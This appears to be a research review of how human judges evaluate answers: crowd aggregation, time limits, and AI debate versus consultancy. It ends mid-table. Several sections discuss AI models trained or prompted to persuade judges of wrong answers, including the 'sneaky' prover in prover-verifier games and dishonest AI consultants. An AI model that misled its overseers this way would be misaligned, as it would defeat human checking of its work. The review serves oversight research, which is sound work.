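
### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Some judges are consistently better than others, and their stated confidence may not show which ones. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree and disagree, without an answer key.

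Suppose that several judges accept or reject each of a set of answers. The model gives each judge two unknown rates, the share of correct answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. The second is the judge's false positive rate. The calculation alternates between estimating these rates and estimating which answers are correct:

1. For each answer, start with the share of judges who accepted it as the probability that it is correct.
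2. Use these probabilities to estimate each judge's rates. If an answer has a two-thirds chance of being correct, a judge who accepted it gets credit for two-thirds of a correct acceptance and blame for one-third of a false one. Also estimate what share of all answers are correct.
3. Use the judges' rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

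The third step uses Bayes' rule. If a share *π* of all answers are correct, the probability that a particular answer is correct is

*πA* / (*πA* + (1 − *π*)*B*).

Here, *A* is the probability that these judges give these verdicts if the answer is correct, and *B* is the same probability if it is wrong. In the model, the judges err independently, so *A* and *B* are each the product of one probability per judge.

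This method can overrule a majority. Suppose two lenient judges each accept 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, while a strict judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If both lenient judges accept an answer and the strict one rejects it, *A* is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.090 and *B* is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.324. If half of all answers are correct, this one has only a 22% chance of being correct, even though two of the three judges accepted it.

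Two rates for each judge are useful in consultancy, where some judges may trust the consultant too readily. In a debate with the answers in random order, the labels "first" and "second" don't indicate which answer is correct, so a single accuracy for each judge is enough.

Like selecting judges by their agreement with one another, the model can treat a shared error as the truth. It would fit the data equally well if every answer were reversed and every judge's rates changed to match. Starting from the majority's opinion favors the version in which most judges are usually right, which is wrong if most of them have been fooled. Workers who copy answers from the same chatbot also break the assumption of independent errors, and the model may then rate them as the best judges.

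It also needs a lot of data. Parrish's workers averaged about 23 tasks per condition, and with that few, the estimate of one worker's accuracy would have a standard error of about ten percentage points even with a perfect answer key. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a simple majority did better than Dawid–Skene and similar models when there were 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. In a small judging study, a researcher might reasonably compute both and look closely at the questions where they differ.

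With more data, weighting workers can be better than excluding them. *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) studied MTurk workers who rated translations from 0 to 100. The usual procedure mixed 30 control items, including deliberately damaged translations, into every 100 translations. It discarded the ratings of workers who failed to score the damaged ones significantly lower. About two-thirds of the 256 workers who rated Turkish-to-English translations failed the quality checks. Across all languages, the checks rejected about a third of the workers whose ratings were fairly accurate.

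Mathur and colleagues kept every worker and estimated how generous each one was compared with the others, and how consistently their ratings followed the estimated quality of the translations. They gave more weight to the more consistent workers. With five workers per translation, the weighted ratings correlated at 0.72 with the reference scores, compared with 0.65 for an average that only adjusted for differences in how workers used the scale.

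The reference scores were averages of scores from at least 15 workers who had passed the quality checks, so the experiment shows that weighting recovers the opinion of a larger crowd more efficiently, but not that this opinion is correct. The method was also wrong about one very poor worker, who gave 0 to every translation in one batch and 100 to most of those in another.

### When pooled non-experts match experts

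Whether a crowd can replace an expert depends on why its members make mistakes. On simple labelling tasks, such as deciding what emotion a headline expresses, most people can find a reasonable answer if they pay attention. Their mistakes are mostly lapses of attention, which differ from person to person, so combining a few labels removes many of them. This is why early studies of crowdsourced language labelling, the best known by Snow and colleagues in 2008, had encouraging results.

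Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, found a task on which this approach failed. Eight computer systems had written summaries on 44 topics, each from ten news articles. Experts had already rated these summaries, and Gillick and Liu had two MTurk workers rate each one from 1 to 10. One system was a baseline that copied the first sentences of the most recent article, up to 100 words.

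The experts ranked the baseline sixth for overall quality, significantly below the three best systems. The workers ranked it first, though its lead over those three was not significant. Both groups gave it the highest score for language, which is unsurprising because a journalist had written the sentences to be read in that order. Gillick and Liu concluded that the workers had trouble separating a summary's readability from its content.

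The workers' ratings were also noisy, and two workers who rated the same summary differed by an average of 2.4 points. Differences between workers explained 44% of the variation in their ratings for overall quality, while differences between the systems explained only 5%. More ratings would reduce the noise, but Gillick and Liu doubted that they would produce the experts' ranking. If most people prefer a fluent summary to an informative one, averaging more ratings will not remove that preference.

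The comparison was not entirely fair to the workers, who saw only two reference summaries written by experts and not the original articles. Gillick and Liu suggest that a redesigned task might have helped. The experts were not perfectly reliable either, since the same expert gave two identical summaries the same score only slightly more than half the time.

Later studies of AI-written text suggest something similar. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), Prolific workers compared answers that AI systems had written from retrieved documents. The researchers checked a sample of the comparisons against experts and found no systematic failure. But they had not asked the workers about factual correctness, because judging it would have required comparing the answers with the sources in detail. The result supports using crowds to compare some other qualities of a useful answer,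 but not to decide whether it is true.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) describes a harder task, in which 468 Prolific workers looked for problems in 900 AI assistant responses, with about five workers per response. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32 (1 is perfect), while agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average was 0.58. The researchers examined cases where the model and the workers disagreed, and usually sided with the model. They suggest that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or spent too little time on each response. The comparison is weak evidence about accuracy because there was no expert answer key and the researchers were checking a system they had built.

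Pooling judgments should help least on technical answers. A judge who cannot follow a calculation has to guess or go by how convincing the explanation sounds. Pooling pure guesses still gives an accuracy of 50%, however many judges there are, and accuracy is lower still if the judges all find the same wrong explanation convincing. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) claims that crowdsourced evaluation fails on tasks that require knowledge of a field. That seems right for unaided judges, but the paper argues for the claim without measuring it, and few studies have directly tested pooled lay judgments on technical answers.

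The nearest recent comparison involves people with some training. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts and junior researchers sorted research pitches into four levels of quality. Excluding ties, the experts' majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches and the juniors' on 40.8%. But the junior panels were larger, and with panels of equal size the juniors' accuracy fell to 36.1%. The extra judges therefore seem to have partly made up for the juniors' lack of expertise.

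This does not show that a crowd of amateurs could do the same, because the juniors already knew something about research and the experts were poor judges too. Agreement within each panel was barely above chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.05 for the experts and 0.03 for the juniors.

Experts agree far more about technical answers that have a definite solution. For *EngTrace* (2025), three specialists in each of five branches of engineering checked solutions written by language models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.97 on whether the final answer was correct and 0.78 on individual steps. A non-expert majority that often disagreed with such a panel would almost certainly be wrong, whereas similar disagreement about research pitches would be hard to interpret.

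Researchers who need reliable verdicts on technical answers tend to pay for specialists. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of models that evaluate other models' answers, Surge AI recruited experts in mathematics and 30 other subjects at $250 an hour. The researchers still combined several experts' verdicts by majority vote. The experts at first agreed unanimously on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time, and better instructions raised this to 75%.

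At that price, a researcher can have experts check only a sample. Gillick and Liu advise anyone who uses non-expert judges to include some items that experts have already rated. In a judging study, these items should include wrong answers that sound convincing, since a crowd is most likely to agree and be mistaken about those.

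## How long judges get and what it does to accuracy

Researchers limit judges' time to stop them from reading the whole source and finding the answer themselves, and to imitate real supervision, where human attention is scarce. Checking 100,000 model outputs takes 2,500 hours at 90 seconds each but 100,000 hours at an hour each.

These aims can require different limits. Bowman and colleagues gave their judges five minutes, which was already too short to read the whole story. To imitate real supervision, a researcher would have to match the time a paid rater spends on each output, which may be much less. But a very short limit can spoil the experiment by leaving judges no time to read the help. Michael and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the story and letting the judge decide when to end the debate.

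### The speed-accuracy curve

Psychologists have long studied how accuracy depends on the time available. When they make people answer at different moments, accuracy typically stays at chance briefly, rises quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. For a question with two possible answers, a simple formula with this shape is

accuracy after time *t* = ½ + (*c* − ½)(1 − *e*^(−(*t* − *d*)/*τ*)), for *t* greater than *d*.

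Here, *c* is the ceiling, *d* is the delay before the evidence starts to help, and *τ* measures how slowly accuracy rises. Psychologists usually fit this curve to a measure of sensitivity instead of raw accuracy, but percentages are easier to follow.

The table applies the formula to three ways of answering a question about a story. The numbers are invented, and the delay is 20 seconds in each case. Searching for key words has a ceiling of 80% and a *τ* of 15 seconds. Reading the experts' arguments and checking their excerpts has the same ceiling and a *τ* of 60 seconds. Reading the whole story has a ceiling of 95% and a *τ* of 20 minutes.

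| Time allowed | Searching for key words | Checking the arguments | Reading the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 78% | 65% | 51% |
| 90 seconds | 80% | 71% | 53% |
| 120 seconds | 80% | 74% | 54% |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 80% | 93% |

A researcher who tested only limits between 60 and 120 seconds would see accuracy rise by about two points, both for judges who search and for judges who read the whole story. But the searchers are already close to their maximum accuracy, while the readers would improve much more with more time. A small difference between two limits therefore doesn't show that judges have had enough time. The researcher also needs to know how accurate they would be with a much longer limit.

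The time limit also affects how useful an expert's help appears. In this example, judges who check the arguments score 20 points higher than those who read the story when both have two minutes, but 13 points lower when both have an hour.

### Sixty, ninety or 120 seconds with a story

The judges in the study by Parrish and colleagues could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then started a timer, which revealed the story and any excerpts or arguments for 90 seconds. When these disappeared, the judge had another 30 seconds to choose and submit an answer. Parrish and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong.

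The researchers tested different limits on their pilot group while the writers were still producing arguments. In the first round, every judge had 60 seconds. Several judges who saw the arguments said this was too short, so in the second round they allowed 90 seconds on half of the questions. In the third round, they allowed 90 seconds on half and 120 on the other half.

The judges had good reason to complain. For each answer, a writer could supply an argument of up to 500 characters and three excerpts of up to 250 characters each. The text for both answers could total 2,500 characters, or roughly 440 words, which takes about 110 seconds to read at 240 words per minute. The arguments alone could take about 44 seconds.

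Yet the longer limits made little difference. Parrish and colleagues report that accuracy rose only very slightly when the limit went from 60 to 90 seconds. In the main text, they say that judges tended to be slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90, but in the appendix they refer to an increase in accuracy with longer limits, which was largest when judges had only the story. Both could be true if extra time helped judges who had only the story but not the others. This is hard to settle because the researchers published the accuracies as a chart without exact figures.

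The results are also hard to interpret because the limits rose from one round to the next and 42 of the 55 judges took part in all three rounds. No round used both the 60-second and 120-second limits, so comparing those two limits also means comparing less experienced judges with more experienced ones. Practice would tend to make the longer limit look better than it was.

Meanwhile, the writers may have been getting better at misleading the judges. They earned $0.50 when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, but only $0.10 for a correct one, and they could see how their earlier arguments had done. If later arguments for wrong answers were more persuasive, the longer limits would look worse than they were. This would not affect judges who saw only the story, which might explain why the increase was largest for them. Comparing two limits within the same round avoids both problems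 if the researcher divides the questions at random.

### Time allowed and time used

A longer limit can help only judges who would use the extra time. In the main study, the median judge used 54 to 69 of the 90 seconds. If one judge in five ran out of time, and extra time made those judges ten points more accurate, overall accuracy would rise by two points.

Judges also had little financial reason to continue. The bonus for a correct answer was $0.40, so another minute that raised a judge's chance of being right by ten percentage points would earn only four cents on average. The pilot therefore tested the effect of allowing judges more time, which is different from the effect of judges spending more time.

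Parrish and colleagues found a very slight positive relationship between workers' average time and their accuracy among judges who saw arguments, but it was not statistically significant. This result also leaves open whether more time would improve accuracy, because workers chose how long to spend, and slower readers may have needed longer to reach the same accuracy. Suppose one judge is right 70% of the time after 45 seconds, while a slower reader needs 75 seconds to do as well. Time and accuracy are unrelated across these two judges, but each might still gain five percentage points from another half-minute.

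Question difficulty causes a similar problem. A judge who finds a decisive passage can stop at once, while a judge who finds nothing may search until the timer runs out. Quick answers would then be right more often than slow ones, even if extra time always helped.

### From 45 seconds to an hour

QuALITY, by Pang and colleagues, tested a much wider range of time limits. It recruited 45 MTurk workers who could take part in two tasks, one with a strict time limit and one with none. In the timed task, workers first read a question and its four options at their own pace. They then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to answer after it disappeared.

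These workers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time. In the untimed task, they read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it in about 50 to 60 minutes, and 91.2% of their answers matched the key. That figure is slightly inflated because their answers helped determine the key. Even so, accuracy must rise a great deal somewhere between 45 seconds and an hour, and limits of 60 to 120 seconds cover very little of that range.

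A rough calculation suggests that accuracy rises only slowly just after 45 seconds. If timed workers either found the answer or guessed among the four options, they must have found it for about 31% of the questions to be right 48.2% of the time. With only two options, the same workers would be right about 65% of the time. Parrish's judges had two options and twice as long, and those who saw only the story were right on between 62.5% and 70.2% of questions, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. The comparison is loose because the researchers deliberately chose a tempting wrong option, but it agrees with the pilot results. Judges may find whatever a quick search can find in about 45 seconds, and may need many more minutes to do much better.

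Practice on the timed QuALITY task made a larger difference than any of the time limits in Parrish's pilot. Accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first of six rounds to 58.4% in the last, under the same time limit. Pang and colleagues thought workers had probably learned better ways to search. Pay also rose slightly after the first round, and the questions changed, so practice may not account for the whole increase. If they had also lengthened the time limit each round, they could easily have attributed the 19-point gain to the extra time.

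### Choosing hard questions from timed failures

A question entered QuALITY's hard subset if at least three of its five timed workers got it wrong. Question writers earned a $1.20 bonus for every clear question that passed this test, so they had a reason to write questions that nobody could answer with a quick search.

Whether a question counts as hard therefore depends partly on who the timed workers were and how much practice they had, so the same question could be hard in an early round and easy in a later one. If every question were equally difficult and the workers answered independently, 69% of questions would count as hard at the first round's accuracy, but only 35% at the last round's. Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. At the other extreme, if all workers could answer the same questions, the share would fall from about 61% to 42%.

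Luck also affects how hard a question looks. If 70% of timed workers can answer a question, there is still a 16% chance that at least three out of five will get it wrong. Questions missed by chance will look easier when new judges try them, even if those judges have no more time.

Parrish and colleagues found something similar when they reused the timed results to choose wrong options. They kept an option if at least three of the five timed workers had chosen it, if most full-text readers had called it the best distractor, or both. They expected options that had fooled the timed workers to be harder for judges who also had little time. But judges who saw only the story did better on those options, answering correctly 70.2% of the time when an option met only the timed criterion and 62.5% when it met only the full-text one.

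Parrish and colleagues did not have a convincing explanation for the difference. Luck in the original selection could account for part of it, because some options had attracted three workers by chance. Another possibility is that workers fail in 45 seconds mainly because they cannot find the relevant passage, which is easier with more time and fewer options to search for. An option that tempts people who have read the whole story may depend on a misunderstanding that searching doesn't correct. A researcher who wants wrong answers that remain persuasive should probably give more weight to the full-text readers.

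### Rating answers under a countdown

Savenkov, Weitzner and Agichtein (2016) tested the time limit more directly in *Crowdsourcing for (almost) Real-time Question Answering*. They showed MTurk workers 100 questions from Yahoo! Answers, each with three computer-generated answers. One group had a visible 60-second countdown and the other had no limit. Three workers in each group rated every answer from 1 (bad) to 4 (excellent), giving 1,800 ratings in total.

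The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall, they correlated at 0.52 with ratings by official assessors, who used the extreme scores more often than the workers did. Savenkov and colleagues concluded that a minute is generally enough to judge three answers.

The 60-second countdown rarely forced anyone to stop, because the median worker in both groups rated all three answers in about 22 to 25 seconds. Answers by the best automatic system averaged 137 words. If the rated answers were about as long, reading three of them would take more than a minute and a half, so most workers must have skimmed, with or without a limit. The experiment therefore shows only that a 60-second limit does little harm to people who would have spent 25 seconds anyway. It can't show how accurate they would have been if they had read everything.

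Savenkov and colleagues also asked workers to write answers to 1,087 questions, and the countdown did affect this task. Answers written with the countdown averaged 127 characters, compared with 191 without it, and other workers rated them lower. Writing an answer often takes about a minute, so the same limit affected many more people. Savenkov and colleagues don't say whether they assigned workers to groups at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed to either result.

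Research on search engines has found that time limits can even improve judgements. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a topic and compared their answers with those of professional assessors. The crowdworkers agreed more with the professionals when they had a time limit, and agreed most at 25 to 30 seconds per document. A countdown may help by keeping people from doing something else at the same time, in which case judges who are already concentrating would gain less.

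*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) reports a related experiment in which 60 participants had 15, 30 or 60 seconds per document. Even 15 seconds did not significantly reduce quality. *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) describes what appears to be the same experiment and says quality differed slightly between the limits. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the limits are equivalent, because a small study can easily miss a difference of a few points.

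Participants in the 2019 study also judged short summaries about as well as full documents, and they most liked having 60 seconds with a summary. So shortening the material can save as much time as hurrying the judge, with less strain. But these results may not carry over to debates. A judge can often tell from a few sentences whether a document is about a topic, but can easily overlook the single detail that makes a persuasive argument false. The documents also hadn't been selected to mislead the judge.

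### Forty-five seconds for a mathematics solution

The studies of stories use a time limit to make the judge less knowledgeable than the expert. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, instead used one to measure how easily people can check a model's reasoning, which they call legibility. Their questions were grade-school mathematics problems, which most adults could eventually solve by themselves.

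Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model only to produce correct final answers. Its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. To prevent this, they developed a training method with two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A much larger model, the prover, then learns to write solutions that convince the verifier. In its helpful role, the prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and in its sneaky role for doing so with wrong ones. At the start of the next round, the researchers train a new verifier on examples that include the latest solutions, so that it learns to catch the earlier tricks.

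The verifier stands in for a human judge, who is too slow and expensive to use throughout training. The method is useful for oversight only if solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues therefore recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They collected 15,983 judgements, or about 213 per person, and nobody worked for more than four hours. The contractors received no feedback and earned the same whether they were right or wrong.

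The researchers controlled this experiment more carefully than many of the earlier ones. They assigned solutions to contractors at random and showed each contractor equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. Without this balance, a contractor who accepted everything would seem more accurate as the model improved. The researchers also removed four contractors whose accuracy was no better than chance, along with problems for which the model had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions.

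People could reliably tell the original model's correct solutions from its wrong ones. After the researchers trained the model only for correct answers, people judged its solutions less accurately and took longer to reach correct verdicts. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where supervision is most useful. With the new method, people's accuracy and speed both improved from one round to the next. By the end, they could check the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful model solved many more problems. Kirchner and colleagues show these results in charts and do not give exact accuracies.

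The time limit affects what this result means, because contractors had only 45 seconds to read both the problem and the solution. One example, about the combined weight of several animals, has roughly 240 words in all, plus a long chain of additions. At 240 words per minute, reading it takes about a minute, before any checking. Contractors were told in the instructions that they might not have time to read everything and should guess if necessary. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

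With so little time, length alone can make a solution hard to judge. After 45 seconds, people might do little better than guess on either a long solution in clear steps or a short one that makes no sense. After five minutes, many could check the long one, but the short one would still baffle them. Kirchner and colleagues found that the model trained only for correctness wrote solutions that were longer and made less sense, and an experiment with one time limit cannot separate the two effects. A second group with several minutes per solution could have shown how much of the loss in accuracy was due to length.

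Their measure of speed also has a weakness. It averages the time for correct verdicts only, so the mix of solutions and people it covers changes as accuracy falls. If contractors correctly judge only the easiest solutions in a bad set, their average time could be misleadingly short. Accuracy and speed moved in the same direction in this experiment, so this problem probably doesn't explain the main result.

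### The flawed pilot

In an earlier pilot, which was a weaker experiment, ten contractors had 60 seconds to judge each solution, including those by the sneaky model. They were less accurate on sneaky solutions from later rounds. This is one of the paper's most worrying findings because it suggests that training the model to deceive a small verifier also taught it to deceive people.

However, every contractor judged the rounds in the same order, spread over a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that learning or tiredness may have affected the results. Learning would have hidden part of the decline by making people better at the later rounds, whereas tiredness would have exaggerated it. Contractors who became more willing to accept answers over the month would also have produced the same pattern, because the sneaky solutions were meant to be wrong. The researchers attach a warning to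 the chart but state the result without one in the abstract.

The pilot and the main experiment also differ in their time limit, number of people and order of solutions, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. The evidence that helpful solutions became easier to check is much stronger than the evidence that sneaky ones became harder to catch.

Later work has not filled this gap. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, point out that the model trained with this method reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They instead let one model solve the problem and trained a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. This preserved nearly all of the first model's accuracy, and the rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better structured. But they did not test the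 solutions with human judges, so it remains unknown whether people could check them faster.

### When half an hour is not enough

Extra time helps a judge only if the judge can use it to work out the answer. A judge who reads a science-fiction story for an hour knows nearly everything relevant to a question about it, but half an hour of reading about quantum mechanics is not enough to learn what a physicist knows.

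The best-known evidence comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web, but they answered only 34% correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

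The GPQA non-experts had about 40 times as long as the QuALITY workers and were less accurate. The two groups differed mainly in how accurate they could become with the skills they had. Nearly everyone who reads English can approach the accuracy of the people who wrote the answer key for a story, so removing the time limit removes the gap between judge and expert, but in graduate-level science non-experts still trail experts after half an hour.

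GPQA did not assign its non-experts to different time limits, so it does not show that extra time is useless on technical questions. A person who studied for months would presumably do better. The experts' score also shows that some questions were extremely difficult or that their answers were open to dispute. The non-experts had no expert arguing for an answer, so their score is weak evidence of how well they could judge a debate.

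A 90-second limit on stories is probably a poor way to simulate a lack of expertise. A hurried reader can understand any sentence an expert quotes and tell whether it bears on the question. Someone who doesn't know the subject may not understand the evidence even after reading it many times. An expert's quotation can therefore remove much of the hurried reader's disadvantage but little of the non-expert's.

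The mathematics problems Kirchner and colleagues used are technical in form but resemble the stories in this respect, since most adults with enough time and a calculator could find the errors. The results apply to supervisors who are short of time, and much less to supervisors who would not understand a correct proof.

### Choosing a window

A researcher setting a time limit can start by estimating how long judges need to read the help they are given. Two 500-character arguments take about 44 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so a 45-second limit would leave almost no time to compare them with the story. Slower readers need longer. If the limit is only meant to keep judges from reading the whole story, it can be several times the reading time of the help and still be far shorter than the 15 to 30 minutes a story takes.

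The next step is to test time limits that are far apart. Parrish's longest limit was only twice the shortest, whereas *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), a study of crowdworkers who classified images, used viewing times from 100 to 2,500 milliseconds, a 25-fold range. For questions about stories, limits of 30 seconds, two minutes and eight minutes would show much more of how accuracy changes with time than limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Adding a group that reads the whole story would show how high accuracy can go.

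Researchers should then assign the time limits at random. Each judge can work under every limit, in random order and with different questions for each, while other judges answer the same questions under the other limits. This keeps the effects of practice, ability and difficulty from being mistaken for the effect of time. Such experiments seem to be rare for debates and other tasks in which someone argues for a false answer, so most researchers have chosen their time limits without knowing how more or less time would change accuracy.

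Judges should know their time limit before they start, because it changes how they work. Someone with 45 seconds will probably search for a key word immediately, while someone who expects ten minutes may begin at the first paragraph. Cutting off a judge who expected ten minutes after only 45 seconds would make judges seem less accurate under the short limit than they are when they can plan for it.

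Showing that two time limits give the same accuracy takes many judgements. When accuracy is around 70%, a researcher needs about 330 judgements under each limit for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 3,700 for a three-point difference. Both figures assume that the judgements are independent, and the researcher needs more when the same people answer many questions.

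A researcher who wants to imitate scarce attention should also consider how to divide it. Three minutes of human time could go to one judge or to three judges with a minute each. In the invented example above, judges who search for key words are right 78% of the time after one minute and 80% after three. A majority of three one-minute judges would be right 88% of the time if their errors were independent, so it is better to hire three. Judges who check the arguments are right 65% of the time after one minute and 78% after three. Under the same assumption, a majority of three one-minute judges would be right only 72% of the time, so it is better to give one judge all three minutes. If the judges tended to make the same mistakes, the majority would be less accurate in both cases.

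### Reporting what the clock measured

A time limit is hard to interpret unless the researcher says what it covers. The QuALITY workers and Kirchner's contractors both had 45 seconds, but the QuALITY workers had already read the question and answer options at their own pace. Researchers should also say whether judges could still see the evidence while choosing an answer, and whether they could use search tools or a calculator.

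How missing answers are scored can also affect accuracy. Both Pang and Parrish counted them as wrong. If 6% of judges run out of time on a question with two options, this rule makes accuracy three percentage points lower than if those judges had guessed. Timeouts are more common under short limits, so the rule can lower measured accuracy there even when judges understand the evidence equally well.

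Researchers should publish how much time judges actually used and what share ran out of time, separately for judges with and without help. If almost everyone finishes early, the results reflect the time judges chose to spend, and paying them by the hour might change the results more than extending the limit would. Reporting accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers is also useful, because judges under time pressure might accept more of both. If half of the answers are correct, this could raise the false positive rate while leaving average accuracy unchanged.

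## How accurate judges are with and without expert help

Three studies tested whether arguments help judges answer questions about QuALITY stories. Parrish et al. found that judges were no more accurate with arguments and excerpts than with the excerpts alone. But Michael et al. and Khan et al. both found that judges' accuracy was about ten percentage points higher after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

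### Excerpts without arguments

Parrish and colleagues show overall accuracy in a chart but give exact figures for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers chose the wrong answer.

| Whom the wrong answer had tempted | Story alone | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full-text readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
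| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

About half of the questions belong in the last row. Assuming the rest are split evenly between the other two rows, overall accuracy was about 67% with the story alone, 73% with excerpts, and 71% with excerpts and arguments.

In every row, excerpts raised accuracy by four to ten points, and adding arguments then lowered it by two to five points. Parrish and colleagues concluded only that arguments had no clear effect, which is reasonable for differences this small. If they had not tested excerpts alone, they would have seen accuracy rise from 67% to 71% and might have reported that debate helps a little.

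The excerpts probably helped because they showed judges where to look. Clicking an excerpt scrolled the story to that passage and highlighted it, so a judge could read the surrounding lines without searching for them. Judges who said they read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who said they did not.

Judges spent some of their 90 seconds reading the arguments, and they tended to favor longer ones. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Each extra excerpt added 4.2 points when there were arguments and 2.8 when there were none. Arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than those for wrong ones, so favoring longer arguments did not help judges choose correctly.

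The writers also could not answer each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by the same research group, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without arguments as with them. Michael and colleagues note that these debates ended after a single refutation. Writers have less reason to avoid false claims when they know nobody can reply.

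### Two debaters or one consultant

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges who saw only quotations from the story chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but only just when the researchers allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.049). A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points.

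Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of four, and revealed 3.5% of the story instead of 5.8%. Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the text, which suggests that the opponent's contribution mattered more than the amount of evidence.

Consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, a high false positive rate. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones.

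Some judges did much better than others. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right. They could be the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hoped to find, or they could have been lucky. Even if every judge had a true accuracy of 84%, each would have a 4% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right, and there were 19 participants.

When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were about as accurate with an opposing debater as without one. They were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, which have no opponent. GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a correct one (74%). It also quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters.

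### Debates between models

Khan and colleagues had better results with model debaters. Their judges were right 88% of the time in debates, 78% in consultancies and 60% without any transcript. The last figure is above the 50% expected from guessing, so judges could sometimes tell which answer was more likely from the wording alone.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in a static version, where judges read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, where judges could comment and ask questions between rounds. Judges were more accurate with debate in both (p = 0.001 and p = 0.048, respectively). Being able to question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers because questions let judges steer the debate toward whatever they are unsure about.

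Before the main test, the researchers ran seven smaller trials with other questions and varying prompts, models and argument lengths. Accuracy in static debates was between 86% and 92% across all the experiments, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every one that included both. When the researchers later used weaker debaters, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, judges were less accurate.

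Khan and colleagues may have got better results because they made their debaters more persuasive. In the main test, the model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and the software kept the one that a second model rated most convincing. But their first trial used GPT-4 without this selection, and debate still did well. Chance may explain part of the disagreement, since Michael and colleagues had so few AI debates and consultancies that their result is compatible with anything from a 15-point disadvantage for debate to an 11-point advantage.

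### The 161 wrong verdicts

In the main test, Khan's judges got 161 of 953 judgements wrong. They were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, so roughly 60 of the errors came from debates and 100 from consultancies. The researchers read the transcript for each error, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and labelled one or more causes.

| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
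|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent properly | 26% | – |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread something or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Correct answer was only implied in the story | 14% | 4% |
| Judge trusted a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | – | 14% |

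The main problem in consultancy is that the consultant may hide evidence for the other answer. A judge who cannot see the story has no good way to tell whether the consultant is hiding evidence or there is none. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present that evidence, and most errors happened when the opponent did this badly.

Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with human debaters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge could not extract key evidence. Each percentage is based on only about 25 errors. The judges also missed clear arguments more often than Khan's judges did (38% of wrong debates, compared with 25%), and a false intuition misled them much more often (29%, compared with 5%), though the two groups of researchers may have applied these labels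 differently.

Both analyses suggest, but do not establish, that more skilled honest debaters would raise accuracy. The researchers labelled only wrong verdicts, so their labels don't show how often the honest side chose poor quotations in debates it won. If poor quotations were common there too, better ones might prevent fewer errors than the 67% suggests. More skilled debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers.

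### Why the results differ

| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
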